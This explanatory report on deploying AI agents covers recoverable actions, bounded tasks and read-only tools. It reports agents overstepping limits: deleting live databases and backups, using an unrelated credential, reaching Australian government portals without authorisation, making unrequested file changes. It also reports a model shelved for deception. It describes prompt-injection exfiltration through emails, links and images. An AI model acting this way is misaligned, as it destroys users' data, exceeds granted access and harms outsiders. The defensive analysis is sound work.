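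Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive that contained the old state file. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, saying this would be cleaner than deleting items one by one.

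The agent's command deleted a database holding two and a half years of students' work, and Amazon's cloud service, AWS, deleted the automatic snapshots with it. Grigorev noticed quickly, but he had no backup left that he could reach. AWS support found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

This time, when Grigorev asked where the database was, the agent accurately answered that it had been deleted. The agent had also advised him at the start to keep his new project separate from the course platform, but he declined because sharing saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Its mistake was to assume that Terraform would delete only the duplicates. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said he had agreed to the command and did not blame the agent.

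PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its database on 24 April 2026. Its founder described the incident in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem in the company's test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but it gave full access to the company's account at Railway, the hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

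PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Two conditions had failed, because the agent had destroyed every recent backup that PocketOS could reach and outsiders were already relying on the missing data. Railway recovered the data within days, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware, but too late to help the firms that Saturday.

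In the explanation that Crane published as a confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Abdelwahab agrees in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that nobody told the agent to delete a database. The agent's description of its reasons is weaker evidence, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards even if something else produced the command.

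The hosting company's statements were unreliable too. On 13 April another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same interface, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

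A later customer asked for the same recovery after a command run inside the database destroyed its contents (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). Someone replied on the forum that the safeguards covered deleting a volume, but not commands that users run inside the database.

All three organisations got their data back, but DataTalks.Club and PocketOS got theirs from copies they hadn't known about and couldn't restore themselves. Anyone deciding what an agent may delete should count only backups that their own staff have restored successfully.

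### How engineers make actions recoverable

Suppose one of the retailer's shops has charged 40 customers twice. The agent has to delete the duplicate sales records, refund the extra payments and email the customers, and each of these actions needs different protection.

The engineers start with staging, which means trying changes on a copy or holding them in a batch for people to inspect before they take effect. Replit now flags changes that could remove data from a live database and lets the user test the app on an updated copy. If the agent's batch would delete 4,000 records instead of 40, an engineer can see that before it affects any customers.

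Next, software takes a snapshot of the database, using a credential that the agent doesn't have. Neon recommends a snapshot at the start of each agent session and before any change to the database's structure. Waghmare and Sufi add that the software should confirm the snapshot before the action goes ahead. If the snapshot fails, the action no longer counts as reversible.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises engineers to "put the recovery path outside the failure domain", so that whatever destroys the data can't also destroy the means of restoring it. Grigorev now exports backups to storage that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night a script tests the latest backup by building a new database from it and running a simple query. This would reveal a missing or unusable backup, but not one full of wrong merges. Grigorev still keeps everything in one AWS account, so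 an agent with full rights to that account could probably delete both the data and the backups.

For the 40 duplicate records, the engineers can use soft deletion, which hides a deleted record immediately but removes it permanently only after a set period. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the PocketOS agent used an interface that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice a mistaken deletion. Forty-eight hours is enough for a missing live database, which customers report within minutes, but not for a sales record that an accountant won't look for until the end of the month.

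The emails can wait as drafts, or in an outbox that sends them an hour later, during which time anyone can cancel them. The delay only helps if a person or software checks the outbox. For example, software could stop a batch of more than 40 messages. Sending the emails last also makes sense, so that a failure earlier in the job comes to light before any customer hears about it.

Refund errors are harder to recover from because the money leaves the retailer. If the agent's software crashes after paying a refund but before recording it, it may pay the customer again when it restarts from its last saved point. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that current systems for restoring agents can repeat payments this way.

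The usual protection combines an effect log with a unique key for each operation. Jarmak describes the sequence:

1. Before each refund, the software records what it is about to do, together with the key.
2. It sends the refund request with that key and then records the result.
3. After a crash, it looks for entries without a result and sends those requests again with the same keys.
4. The payment service recognises a key that it has already processed and returns the earlier result instead of paying twice.

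If the service can't recognise keys, somebody has to check the account before anything is sent again. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes its request afresh on each attempt, so a key computed from the original request may not match the new one. The retailer's software should build the key from something stable, such as the order number and the purpose of the payment.

If a refund goes to the wrong customer anyway, the retailer needs a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Since the 1980s, database engineers have combined these into "sagas", in which each step of a long job has its own compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs those actions in reverse order. For a refund, the compensating action would be a new charge, which the customer may dispute and which might fail if their card has expired. Staging and delays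 are less trouble because they let the retailer catch the mistake before the customer is involved.

### How reversible steps can have an irreversible result

In theory, a sequence of reversible steps is reversible. If *a*⁻¹ undoes *a* and *b*⁻¹ undoes *b*, then running *b*⁻¹ and then *a*⁻¹ undoes *a* followed by *b*. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines reversible actions by inverses of this kind. Kang and colleagues score a sequence by its least reversible step, so a sequence of fully reversible steps gets the highest score.

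Undoing an action often depends on a condition that its description leaves out, such as a backup or a time limit, and another step can change that condition. Suppose the retailer asks an agent to free up storage. On Monday it shortens the period for keeping backups from 30 days to one, a setting that anyone can change back. On Tuesday it deletes an old sales table, which can still be restored from Monday night's backup. By Thursday the only backup left is from Wednesday night, after the deletion, so changing the setting back won't recover the table.

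The DataTalks.Club deletion followed a similar pattern. Unpacking an archive is an ordinary file operation, but here it caused `terraform destroy`, which was meant to remove duplicates, to delete the live platform. *Revisable by Design* treats a task's reversibility as determined by its tools before the work begins, which doesn't fit this case. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible has a similar limitation, because it counts actions one at a time.

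Combined steps can also disclose information. Neither reading a customer record nor opening a web page changes anything, but an agent can put the customer's details into the address of the page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi therefore built a guard that tracks the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, the guard assigns the strictest class to every action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

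The guard was applied to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and could be linked to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. All 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as possible leaks. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Since nobody reran the agent with the guard in place, the test can't show what the agent would have tried next.

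Errors can also build on one another while every step looks reasonable. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) warns that a model with good accuracy on single calls can still fail badly in a chain, because an early mistake corrupts everything that depends on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to trace such mistakes through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the final failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. They often replanned or retried, but this never fully removed the error.

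Restoring an earlier state may not stop an agent from repeating its error. Software can always cut an agent's memory back to an earlier point, but Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. These runs were question-answering and programming tasks in sandboxes, where almost no errors reached an outside system. If an engineer restores the retailer's database and restarts the same agent with the same instructions, the agent could delete the same table again.

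## Bounded tasks and internal use

Besides making errors recoverable, deployers can narrow the task before the agent starts. A bounded task has a stated goal, a checkable end, and enforced limits on tools, data, steps and spending.

### From a vague request to a bounded task

Suppose couriers keep charging the retailer extra because parcels weigh more than its product catalogue lists. A manager could ask an agent to "sort out the product weights", or give it a smaller job with limits.

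| Part of the task | Vague request | Bounded version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sort out the product weights | List the garden products whose catalogue weight differs from the supplier's data sheet by more than 10% |
| Checkable end | None | Each of the 400 garden products appears once, as a match, a mismatch or "no data sheet" |
| Tools | Whatever the manager's account can use | Read the catalogue, read the data sheets, write one file |
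| Data | Whatever the manager's account can open | Garden products and their data sheets |
| Steps | Until the agent decides it has finished | At most 1,000 tool calls |
| Spending | No limit | At most $20 |

The vague request leaves the agent to decide what "sorting out" means, which could reasonably be correcting the catalogue, writing to suppliers or changing the delivery prices. The bounded version only produces a list. A limit of 1,000 tool calls allows two lookups for each product and 200 retries. If the agent reaches the limit, the software stops the run, and the manager can see which products are missing.

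A script can confirm that all 400 products are on the list, but not that the agent read the weights correctly. To check the weights, the manager could compare twenty entries with the data sheets, which takes a few minutes. For other kinds of work, checking accuracy is slow and expensive. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that agents do well at software engineering because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. In law, where agents struggle more, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work.

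Some useful tasks have no guaranteed end. The overnight agent, for example, might never find out why the sales job failed. The engineers can still bound its investigation by asking for either a cause they can reproduce or, after 50 tool calls, a list of what it has ruled out.

A bounded task can still be dangerous. Deleting a customer table, for example, has a clear goal and an end that anyone can check, and it takes only one tool call. Limits on steps and spending mostly prevent waste and endless loops, and they would not have protected PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database in nine seconds. Limits on tools and data do more to reduce the blast radius, meaning everything an error could affect before somebody stops it.

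### Why software has to enforce the limits

These limits are more dependable when software outside the model enforces them, because they then hold even if the model misunderstands the task. The catalogue server can reject any request that the agent's credential doesn't cover, the program that runs the agent can stop it after 1,000 calls, and the retailer's account with the model provider can have a $20 cap. If the manager only typed the limits into her request, the model would weigh them along with everything else it reads and might not follow them.

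Jason Lemkin's repeated instructions to Replit's agent did not protect his database. Wang and colleagues restated the rule when they replicated reported incidents, but most of the harm still occurred.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents go beyond an ordinary request when no attacker is involved. The team built about 7,400 small jobs from 115 real code repositories. In each job, the agent must write a missing function, delete a file, move a function to a different file, or run or test existing code. Eleven measures cover different kinds of misbehaviour, including failure to do the job. To find unrequested file changes, the team compared the files before and after each run. They used a second model to judge from the logs whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing packages.

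The team ran ten combinations of agent program and model: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three open-source agent programs with three models each. The table gives the rate for Claude Code first, then the range across all ten combinations in brackets.

| Unrequested change | Writing code | Managing files | Running or testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created a file | 4.7% (0–10.3%) | 2.0% (0–6.5%) | 79.0% (2.5–79.0%) |
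| Changed an unrelated file | 1.0% (0–3.2%) | 8.0% (0–21.5%) | 8.5% (0–30.0%) |
| Deleted a file | 0% (0–0.5%) | 12.0% (3.5–24.0%) | 0% (0–3.5%) |
| Changed the environment | 9.8% (0–10.0%) | 11.0% (1.0–15.5%) | 28.0% (0.5–53.0%) |

The 79% consists largely of test scripts and drafts that the agent left behind, which a developer can delete in seconds. Wrong deletions are rarer but more serious. In one task, agents had to find and remove a file that didn't belong in its folder, and some removed the wrong one because they hadn't checked how the files depended on one another.

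Success rates don't capture most of this behaviour. Claude Code left extra files in 79% of the jobs that involved running or testing code, but the model that judged the logs rated only 0.5% of those jobs as failures. That model agreed with human reviewers on task success only 72% of the time, so the 0.5% is approximate, but the count of extra files doesn't depend on its judgements. A deployer who wants to know whether an agent stayed within its task should therefore compare the whole system before and after a trial run, as well as check the result.

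The program around the model matters too. With GPT-5 as the model, one agent program created unrequested files in 41% of the jobs that involved running or testing code, and another did so in 2.5%. But the second program also failed 98% of those jobs and may have done less, so it isn't necessarily safer.

Do and colleagues then tested remedies on two of the agent programs, smolagents and OpenHands, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two columns of figures give the average rate over all eleven measures, and the last two give the share of jobs the agent failed.

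| Remedy | Average, smolagents | Average, OpenHands | Failed jobs, smolagents | Failed jobs, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 18.2% | 32% | 40% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 13.0% | 17.0% | 44% | 47% |
| Five narrow tools | 10.5% | 15.8% | 53% | 39% |
| Rules and tools chosen for each job | 6.1% | 12.3% | 24% | 25% |

Written rules barely changed the average, and the agents failed more jobs. The narrow tools, such as one that can edit only the body of a single function, helped more, but failures rose sharply with smolagents, apparently because the agent sometimes picked the wrong tool. The best results came when another model read each request and gave the agent only the rules and tools that suited that request.

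Even then, the agent in OpenHands could use its general file editor and shell commands, and it made some unrequested changes through them. Adding a narrow tool doesn't limit an agent that still has a broad one. To bound the product-weights job, the retailer has to remove the agent's ability to edit the catalogue, even if it gives the agent a tool for writing lists.

The same experiment included Progent, an existing system that enforces permission rules while the agent runs. With Progent, the share of failed jobs fell to 29% in smolagents and 30% in OpenHands, so hard limits don't necessarily make agents complete fewer jobs. But Wang and colleagues found that software checks were weaker when they looked for particular wording in an action, because rephrased attacks still did part of the harm. For that reason, a credential that cannot delete anything is safer than a list of forbidden delete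 commands.

The models in the SWE-Misbehavior tests date from 2025, and newer ones may overstep less often. But progress has not been steady. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Jain also cited how the model reported its work to users, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception than its predecessor.

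Jain's statement didn't include a failure rate, but it did say the model had improved on "laziness". A model that gives up less easily may also be more likely to exceed the limits of its task, though Jain didn't make that connection. OpenAI had separately disclosed that its agents accessed government websites in ways it hadn't intended, but IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) cautions that nobody had established a link between those incidents and this model.

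### Three meanings of "internal"

The advice to start with internal tasks can mean any of three things. An agent has internal users if only the organisation's staff give it work and read its output. Its input is internal if everything it reads comes from inside the organisation. Its effects are internal if nothing it does changes a system or affects a person outside the organisation.

Keeping an agent's users, input and effects internal protects against different problems. Staff know the business, so they are more likely than customers to recognise a wrong answer, and they know whom to tell. Internal input gives strangers fewer chances to feed the agent misleading text. Mistakes with only internal effects are easier to correct because nobody outside has relied on the result.

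| Agent | Users | Data and input | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff help desk that answers IT questions and resets passwords | Internal | Mostly internal, but staff paste in outside emails and web pages | Internal, if the person asking really is an employee |
| Hiring assistant that ranks applicants for a recruiter | Internal | External: CVs and cover letters | External: applicants may lose interviews |
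| Tool that summarises suppliers' emails for the retailer's buyers | Internal | External | Internal while it only summarises; external once it can reply |

All three agents have internal users, so classifying them by users alone would put them in the same category. The help desk agent comes closest to being internal in every sense. Its weak point is verifying identity, since an impostor who gets it to reset an employee's password gains that employee's access to everything else.

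The hiring assistant is internal only in that a recruiter operates it. If it wrongly ranks a good applicant last, the recruiter never meets her, and she cannot know that software made the mistake. The error therefore does not meet the first condition for recovery, that somebody notices it in time.

The email tool reads text from anyone who has the buyers' address, and some of that text could be a prompt injection. The tool can also affect people outside the organisation without sending anything itself, because buyers act on what it reports. If it reports a price of $4.10 as $1.40, a buyer may promise a customer a discount that the retailer can't afford.

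The email tool crosses another boundary if it starts negotiating with a supplier's own agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those where one organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations share agreed rules, and open settings with no central authority. The retailer can inspect, change or switch off every agent within its own organisation but not the supplier's, so control over what happens next depends partly on agreements between the two companies.

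### What organisations did in 2025

By 2025, many teams were already keeping their agents' tasks short and their users internal. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how teams build agents that have real users. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in production and 6 in pilots, for 30 to 90 minutes each. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and focused on 86 systems in production or pilot use. The survey covered 26 fields, most commonly technology, finance and corporate services.

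Respondents could skip any question, so the totals vary. Of the 67 systems whose main users were reported, 52% mainly served employees, 40% outside customers and 8% other software. Of the 60 whose number of steps was reported, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, including 47% that ran fewer than five.

In the interviews, teams said they deployed internally first to reduce reliability and security risks, because errors there had less serious consequences and people were more available to oversee the agent. Pan and colleagues don't say how many of the 20 teams gave these reasons. That number can't be inferred from the 52% either, because an agent that now serves customers may have started with employees, and one that serves employees may have had no other possible users.

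The teams combined internal use with other restrictions. In 16 of the 20 case studies, people had set the sequence of steps in advance. For example, one agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it acts on its own only within each step. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with strict checks on the results. For several systems with write access, changes had to pass rule-based checks in a sandbox before going live.

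The insurance agent also shows that fixed steps don't guarantee that an agent's work can be checked quickly. Its developers learn about mistakes long after the agent has finished, from financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. By contrast, teams with coding agents could compile the code and run tests straight away.

Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. This is a sensible minimum, because a junior employee can't use the agent to open files that are off limits to them. But it gives the agent more access than least privilege would allow. If a payroll manager asks the agent to find out why a printer isn't working, the agent still has access to everyone's salary.

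The main objection to bounded tasks is that restricting agents this way gives up some of what they could do. The teams evidently thought the remaining work was worth having. Among survey respondents who had compared their agent with ordinary software or human work for the same purpose, 83% preferred the agent. That figure probably overstates the preference for agents, because the survey results cover only systems that had reached a pilot or production and leave out teams that tried an agent and gave up.

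The sample has other weaknesses. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network and expanded from there. Most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They recruited survey respondents through AI events, an online course and social networks. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so the 52% figure isn't enough to establish that most agents serve employees. The researchers present their findings as qualitative evidence of how teams work and warn against treating them as fixed estimates.

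The study also didn't compare how much harm different agents caused, so it can't show that internal or short-running agents cause less. The ten-step figure describes common practice in 2025, when models were weaker, and there is no evidence that it marks a safety threshold. Steps also vary in their effects, since reading one line of a log and running a script that alters a thousand records may each count as one step. The retailer would do better to set its step limit from trial runs of the actual job, with some room for retries, and to rely on credentials to prevent serious harm.

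### Whether internal means safe

Keeping an agent internal moves some of the risk onto employees. A help-desk agent that wrongly locks a warehouse worker's account could cost her a day's pay, and an agent that summarises complaints for managers could attach one to the wrong person. Employees can't avoid a system their employer has chosen as easily as customers can switch shops after bad service.

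Internal agents may also have access to an organisation's most sensitive material. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the agents, internal and external together, retrieved confidential data. The interviewed teams said that they currently prioritised quality over security and relied on design choices such as read-only access for security. An organisation that skips those choices because an agent is internal loses the protection that made internal use attractive.

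Work that an organisation considers internal can also affect outsiders. In July 2026, models in an internal OpenAI evaluation affected the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI examined the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know about it until a week after it happened, so even a company with expert staff may not notice an error quickly.

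OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Its later safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The incident shows that agents doing work for internal purposes could reach beyond internal systems. It doesn't suggest that a retailer's read-only agent will break into anything, and testing a frontier model is very different from checking product weights.

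"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The statement came amid a debate over whether AI companies should reserve their most powerful models for their own staff. Those models are more capable than any the retailer can rent, so the stakes are different, but in both cases what an agent can reach depends on its tools and credentials.

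It still makes sense to be stricter about outside use, because a fault in a product can affect millions of people who never chose to test it, while a fault in an internal tool usually affects fewer. Jain said that OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but sets "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The retailer can sensibly demand more evidence before giving an agent to shoppers than before giving one to its own buyers.

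## Read-only tools

Even a bounded internal task needs some access to the organisation's systems, and the common advice is to give an agent read access before write access. An agent is read-only only if its attempts to write would fail, so an instruction not to write is not enough.

### What stops the agent from writing

Suppose the retailer's managers want an agent that answers questions about sales, such as which shops sold the most garden furniture in May. It gets its answers from the live shop database. The engineers could try to make it read-only in three ways:

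- an instruction in the prompt never to change any data
- a tool list with a tool for looking up sales but none for updating or deleting records
- a database account with permission only to read, so that the database refuses every other command

An instruction works only if the model follows it every time. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, calls instructions alone "a weak defense", and Jason Lemkin's experience with Replit's agent supports this.

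The tool list works only if each tool does no more than its name suggests. A tool called "run query" may pass any text to the database, including a command to delete records. The engineers could block commands that contain the word "delete", but a query without that word can still delete rows by calling a function stored in the database.

The tool list protects even less once the agent can run code. Suppose the engineers add a tool that runs Python programs so the agent can make charts. The agent can now write a program that opens its own connection to the database. If the password in the configuration file belongs to an account with write access, the agent can change the data, even though its list still has no tool for doing so.

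The read-only account still protects the data after this change. The agent's program can send any command, but the database checks the account's rights first and rejects any deletion. This is why OpenAI advises organisations to enforce authorisation at the affected resource, which here is the database.

| Situation | Instruction not to write | No write tools | Read-only account |
|---|---|---|---|
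| The model ignores an instruction | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| A query tool passes on any command | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The agent can run its own code | May fail | May fail | Holds if the agent can't reach a stronger credential |

The PocketOS agent found a stronger credential in an unrelated file, so engineers also have to keep such files away from the agent. Sophos describes a program called nono that does this on a developer's own machine by having the operating system's kernel block access to sensitive files. The model cannot override the block.

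The engineers should also test the account. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can make a connection read-only, but the program using the connection can switch that setting off. Some stored functions also run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's. A simple test is to sign in with the agent's account and try to delete a row from a dummy table, both directly and through any functions the account can call.

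A tool can also stop being read-only after approval. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a new write action, and recommends blocking that action until its owner has reviewed it. Wang and colleagues replicated a case in which a tool changed after approval. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the software recognised the tool by its name, and in none of 16 when it compared a digital fingerprint of the tool's description at every call. This check would miss a change to the tool's code if the description stayed the same, so the account's permissions still matter.

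Some tools that appear only to read data also change it, so they don't qualify as read-only even if they are labeled that way. Opening a message in a shared inbox may mark it as read, and a colleague may then skip it. Opening a web link can confirm an order or cancel a subscription.

### What read-only access achieves

An agent with read-only tools cannot directly delete a record or send a payment. Of the 72 cases of real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 32 involved lost data. Another 10 involved data disclosure, which read-only access does not prevent.

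Agents can do much useful work with read-only access, including sorting support messages, summarising complaints and finding the cause of a fault. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running large scientific computations on shared computers. A small read-only service combines the records of each run into a single timeline. When a run fails, an agent receives the failure records and compares them with a list of known faults. A person can trace each of the agent's claims to a logged event or a line in an error report.

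In one case study, this process found three real defects that the ordinary terminal output had obscured. Thareja and colleagues describe their evidence as observational and did not measure how much effort the system saves. Their agent can also edit and resubmit a computation, subject to approval controls, so it isn't read-only overall.

Read-only work also produces a record of the agent's judgement. If the retailer's overnight agent investigates 40 failed jobs, the engineers can compare its diagnoses with the causes they later found. They learn how often it was right without risking a wrong repair. The record will help if they later consider giving it write access, although it can't show how the agent would carry out a repair.

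### Disclosure of private data

Reading can still do irreversible harm because, as OpenAI puts it, "disclosure cannot always be undone". *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, gives the example of an agent that could use its permission to read email to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. The mail server receives the same kind of request in both cases.

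Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break a given set of permissions. They imagine an agent that simulates another program and, if that program finishes, breaks its permissions by deleting everything. A perfect checker could then determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

The proof covers every conceivable agent, so it doesn't rule out checks that work well on most real ones. A read-only account avoids the problem for writes, because the database can block them all without predicting what the agent will do. The database can't block every read, because the agent needs some of the data, and it can't control where that data goes next.

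A web request is the most difficult read-only case, because the page's address can carry data that the site's operator can read in the server log. If the sales agent looks up a delivery problem online and includes a customer's name and street in the search, it has disclosed both. This can happen by accident or through an attack.

Removing the web tool may not close every route for data to leave. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that loading an image or offering the user a link can also send data out. In both cases, the agent may have written the data into the web address. If the retailer's chat window loads images automatically, an answer containing such an image address sends the data as soon as it appears. The engineers therefore have to restrict the chat window as well as the agent.

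### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. With all three, an attacker can use instructions hidden in the untrusted content to make the agent send out the private data. Each may be harmless without the others, so reviewing tools one at a time can miss the danger.

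Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

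Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes to a system as well as messages to the outside. A read-only account prevents the changes but not the messages, so the retailer's tool for summarising suppliers' emails could have all three even if it can't alter any records. The retailer can remove any one of the three properties.

| Property to remove | What the retailer would do | What it would lose |
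|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Let the tool read only messages from its own staff | The summaries of suppliers' emails |
| Private data | Keep past prices and other private messages away from the tool | Comparisons with earlier offers |
| A way out | Show summaries as plain text, with no web access, images or links | Online checks of a supplier's claims |

Removing the agent's ability to communicate externally sacrifices the least usefulness here. If the buyers need web access, the retailer can follow Meta's suggestion and limit the agent to web addresses that come from trusted sources and that the agent did not construct. The agent then can't write a customer's name into an address, though it could in principle reveal a little information by choosing one address over another. An agent's configuration can also change during a session. For example, the agent could research a supplier on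 the web, then permanently lose external communication before it opens the retailer's price list.

Meta acknowledges that its Rule of Two doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in its answers. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems with little human involvement if engineers filter out untrustworthy data. That agent satisfies the rule but could still delete the wrong database. Most cases of real harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue involved no attacker, so the Rule of Two can supplement least privilege but not replace it.

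The danger that the rule addresses is real. In the best-known example, from June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a user's mail and documents, send data out. The user didn't have to click anything in the email, because Copilot retrieved it during a session the user had started. Kumar and colleagues classify this as a demonstration because no source documented harm to a customer.

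Current models resist most published attacks of this type. Wang and colleagues replicated twelve prompt injection exploits against commercial products, including the one against Copilot, and the five main models they tested caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The Copilot exploit failed on every model they tried, including the older ones.

The figure is low partly because the injected text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs. The team later reran eight of the exploits, with changes such as restoring product details that the reports had left out. In these reruns, each of the five models reproduced between zero and four of the eight.

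An attacker can also keep trying. If, for illustration, each malicious email had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeded. Willison makes a similar point about products that claim to stop 95% of attacks. He considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

Data-flow tracking is an alternative to removing one of the three properties. Software records where each piece of data came from and restricts where the agent may send it. With this defence, the five models Wang and colleagues tested caused no harm in 141 sessions. When the team adapted the attacks to get around it, 3 of 62 sessions resulted in harm. This is a good result from a small test, and it depends on someone having marked the private data correctly.

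### The Australian health portals

The Rule of Two concerns data that leaves the organisation, but an agent can also read what it shouldn't on other people's systems, even when its task sounds harmless. In June 2026, an OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia. The government later disclosed that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files on its Medicare statistics portal (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

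OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and apologised. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that the company named four affected agencies.

OpenAI and the Australian government differed over what the agent did. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, a claim still under forensic investigation in late September. Both said there was no evidence of access to personal Medicare or patient records.

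A read-only database account would not have prevented this, because it restricts an agent only on the system that issued the account. On other people's websites, the deployer has to limit which sites and pages the agent can open. Saved sign-ins are a particular risk, since the agents in Wang and colleagues' replication almost always used one to enter the restricted area. The real portal also offered downloads to anonymous visitors, so the replication may not match how the agent got in.

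### Acting on a wrong summary

A read-only agent can also cause harm when people act on its wrong advice. In March 2026, an agent at Meta posted wrong advice on an internal forum. An engineer followed it, assuming that it came from a qualified colleague, according to Evoke Security's *AI Security Risks*. This exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours to employees who had no right to see it. Meta said that nobody accessed the data without authorisation in that time.

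Hacker Noob Tips reports that the agent posted without human approval and that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level. Posting is a write action, so the agent wasn't strictly read-only. But the exposure resulted from the engineer following the agent's advice with their own access, and the same advice in a private chat could have led to the same mistake. A label identifying the author as an AI agent might have made the engineer more careful.

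Kumar and colleagues' registry has 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of them involved real harm. Like the registry's other shares, this isn't a failure rate, but it shows that an AI system can contribute to harm without write access of its own.

Missed items are especially hard to notice. Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 support messages a week, of which 20 are urgent, and its agent wrongly marks one of them as routine. If a manager checks 50 of the 981 messages marked routine at random, she has about a 5% chance of finding the mistake. If the agent makes one such mistake every week, she will take about 20 weeks on average to find the first. The retailer would do better to have staff read every routine message within a day, so that a mistake delays an urgent message by a day at most.

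The agent can link each claim in a summary to the message or log line behind it, as in Pegasus AI Studio. A buyer who sees a surprising price can then check it in the supplier's email in seconds. Links don't show what a summary left out, so anyone making an expensive decision should still read the original.

### Cost and load

A query that changes no data can still disrupt a business. Suppose a manager asks the sales agent to compare every order from the past five years, and the agent queries the live shop database on a Saturday afternoon. The query reads 80 million rows and slows the online checkout, which uses the same database. In PostgreSQL, a long query can also delay a change to a table's structure, and later queries on that table then wait behind the change.

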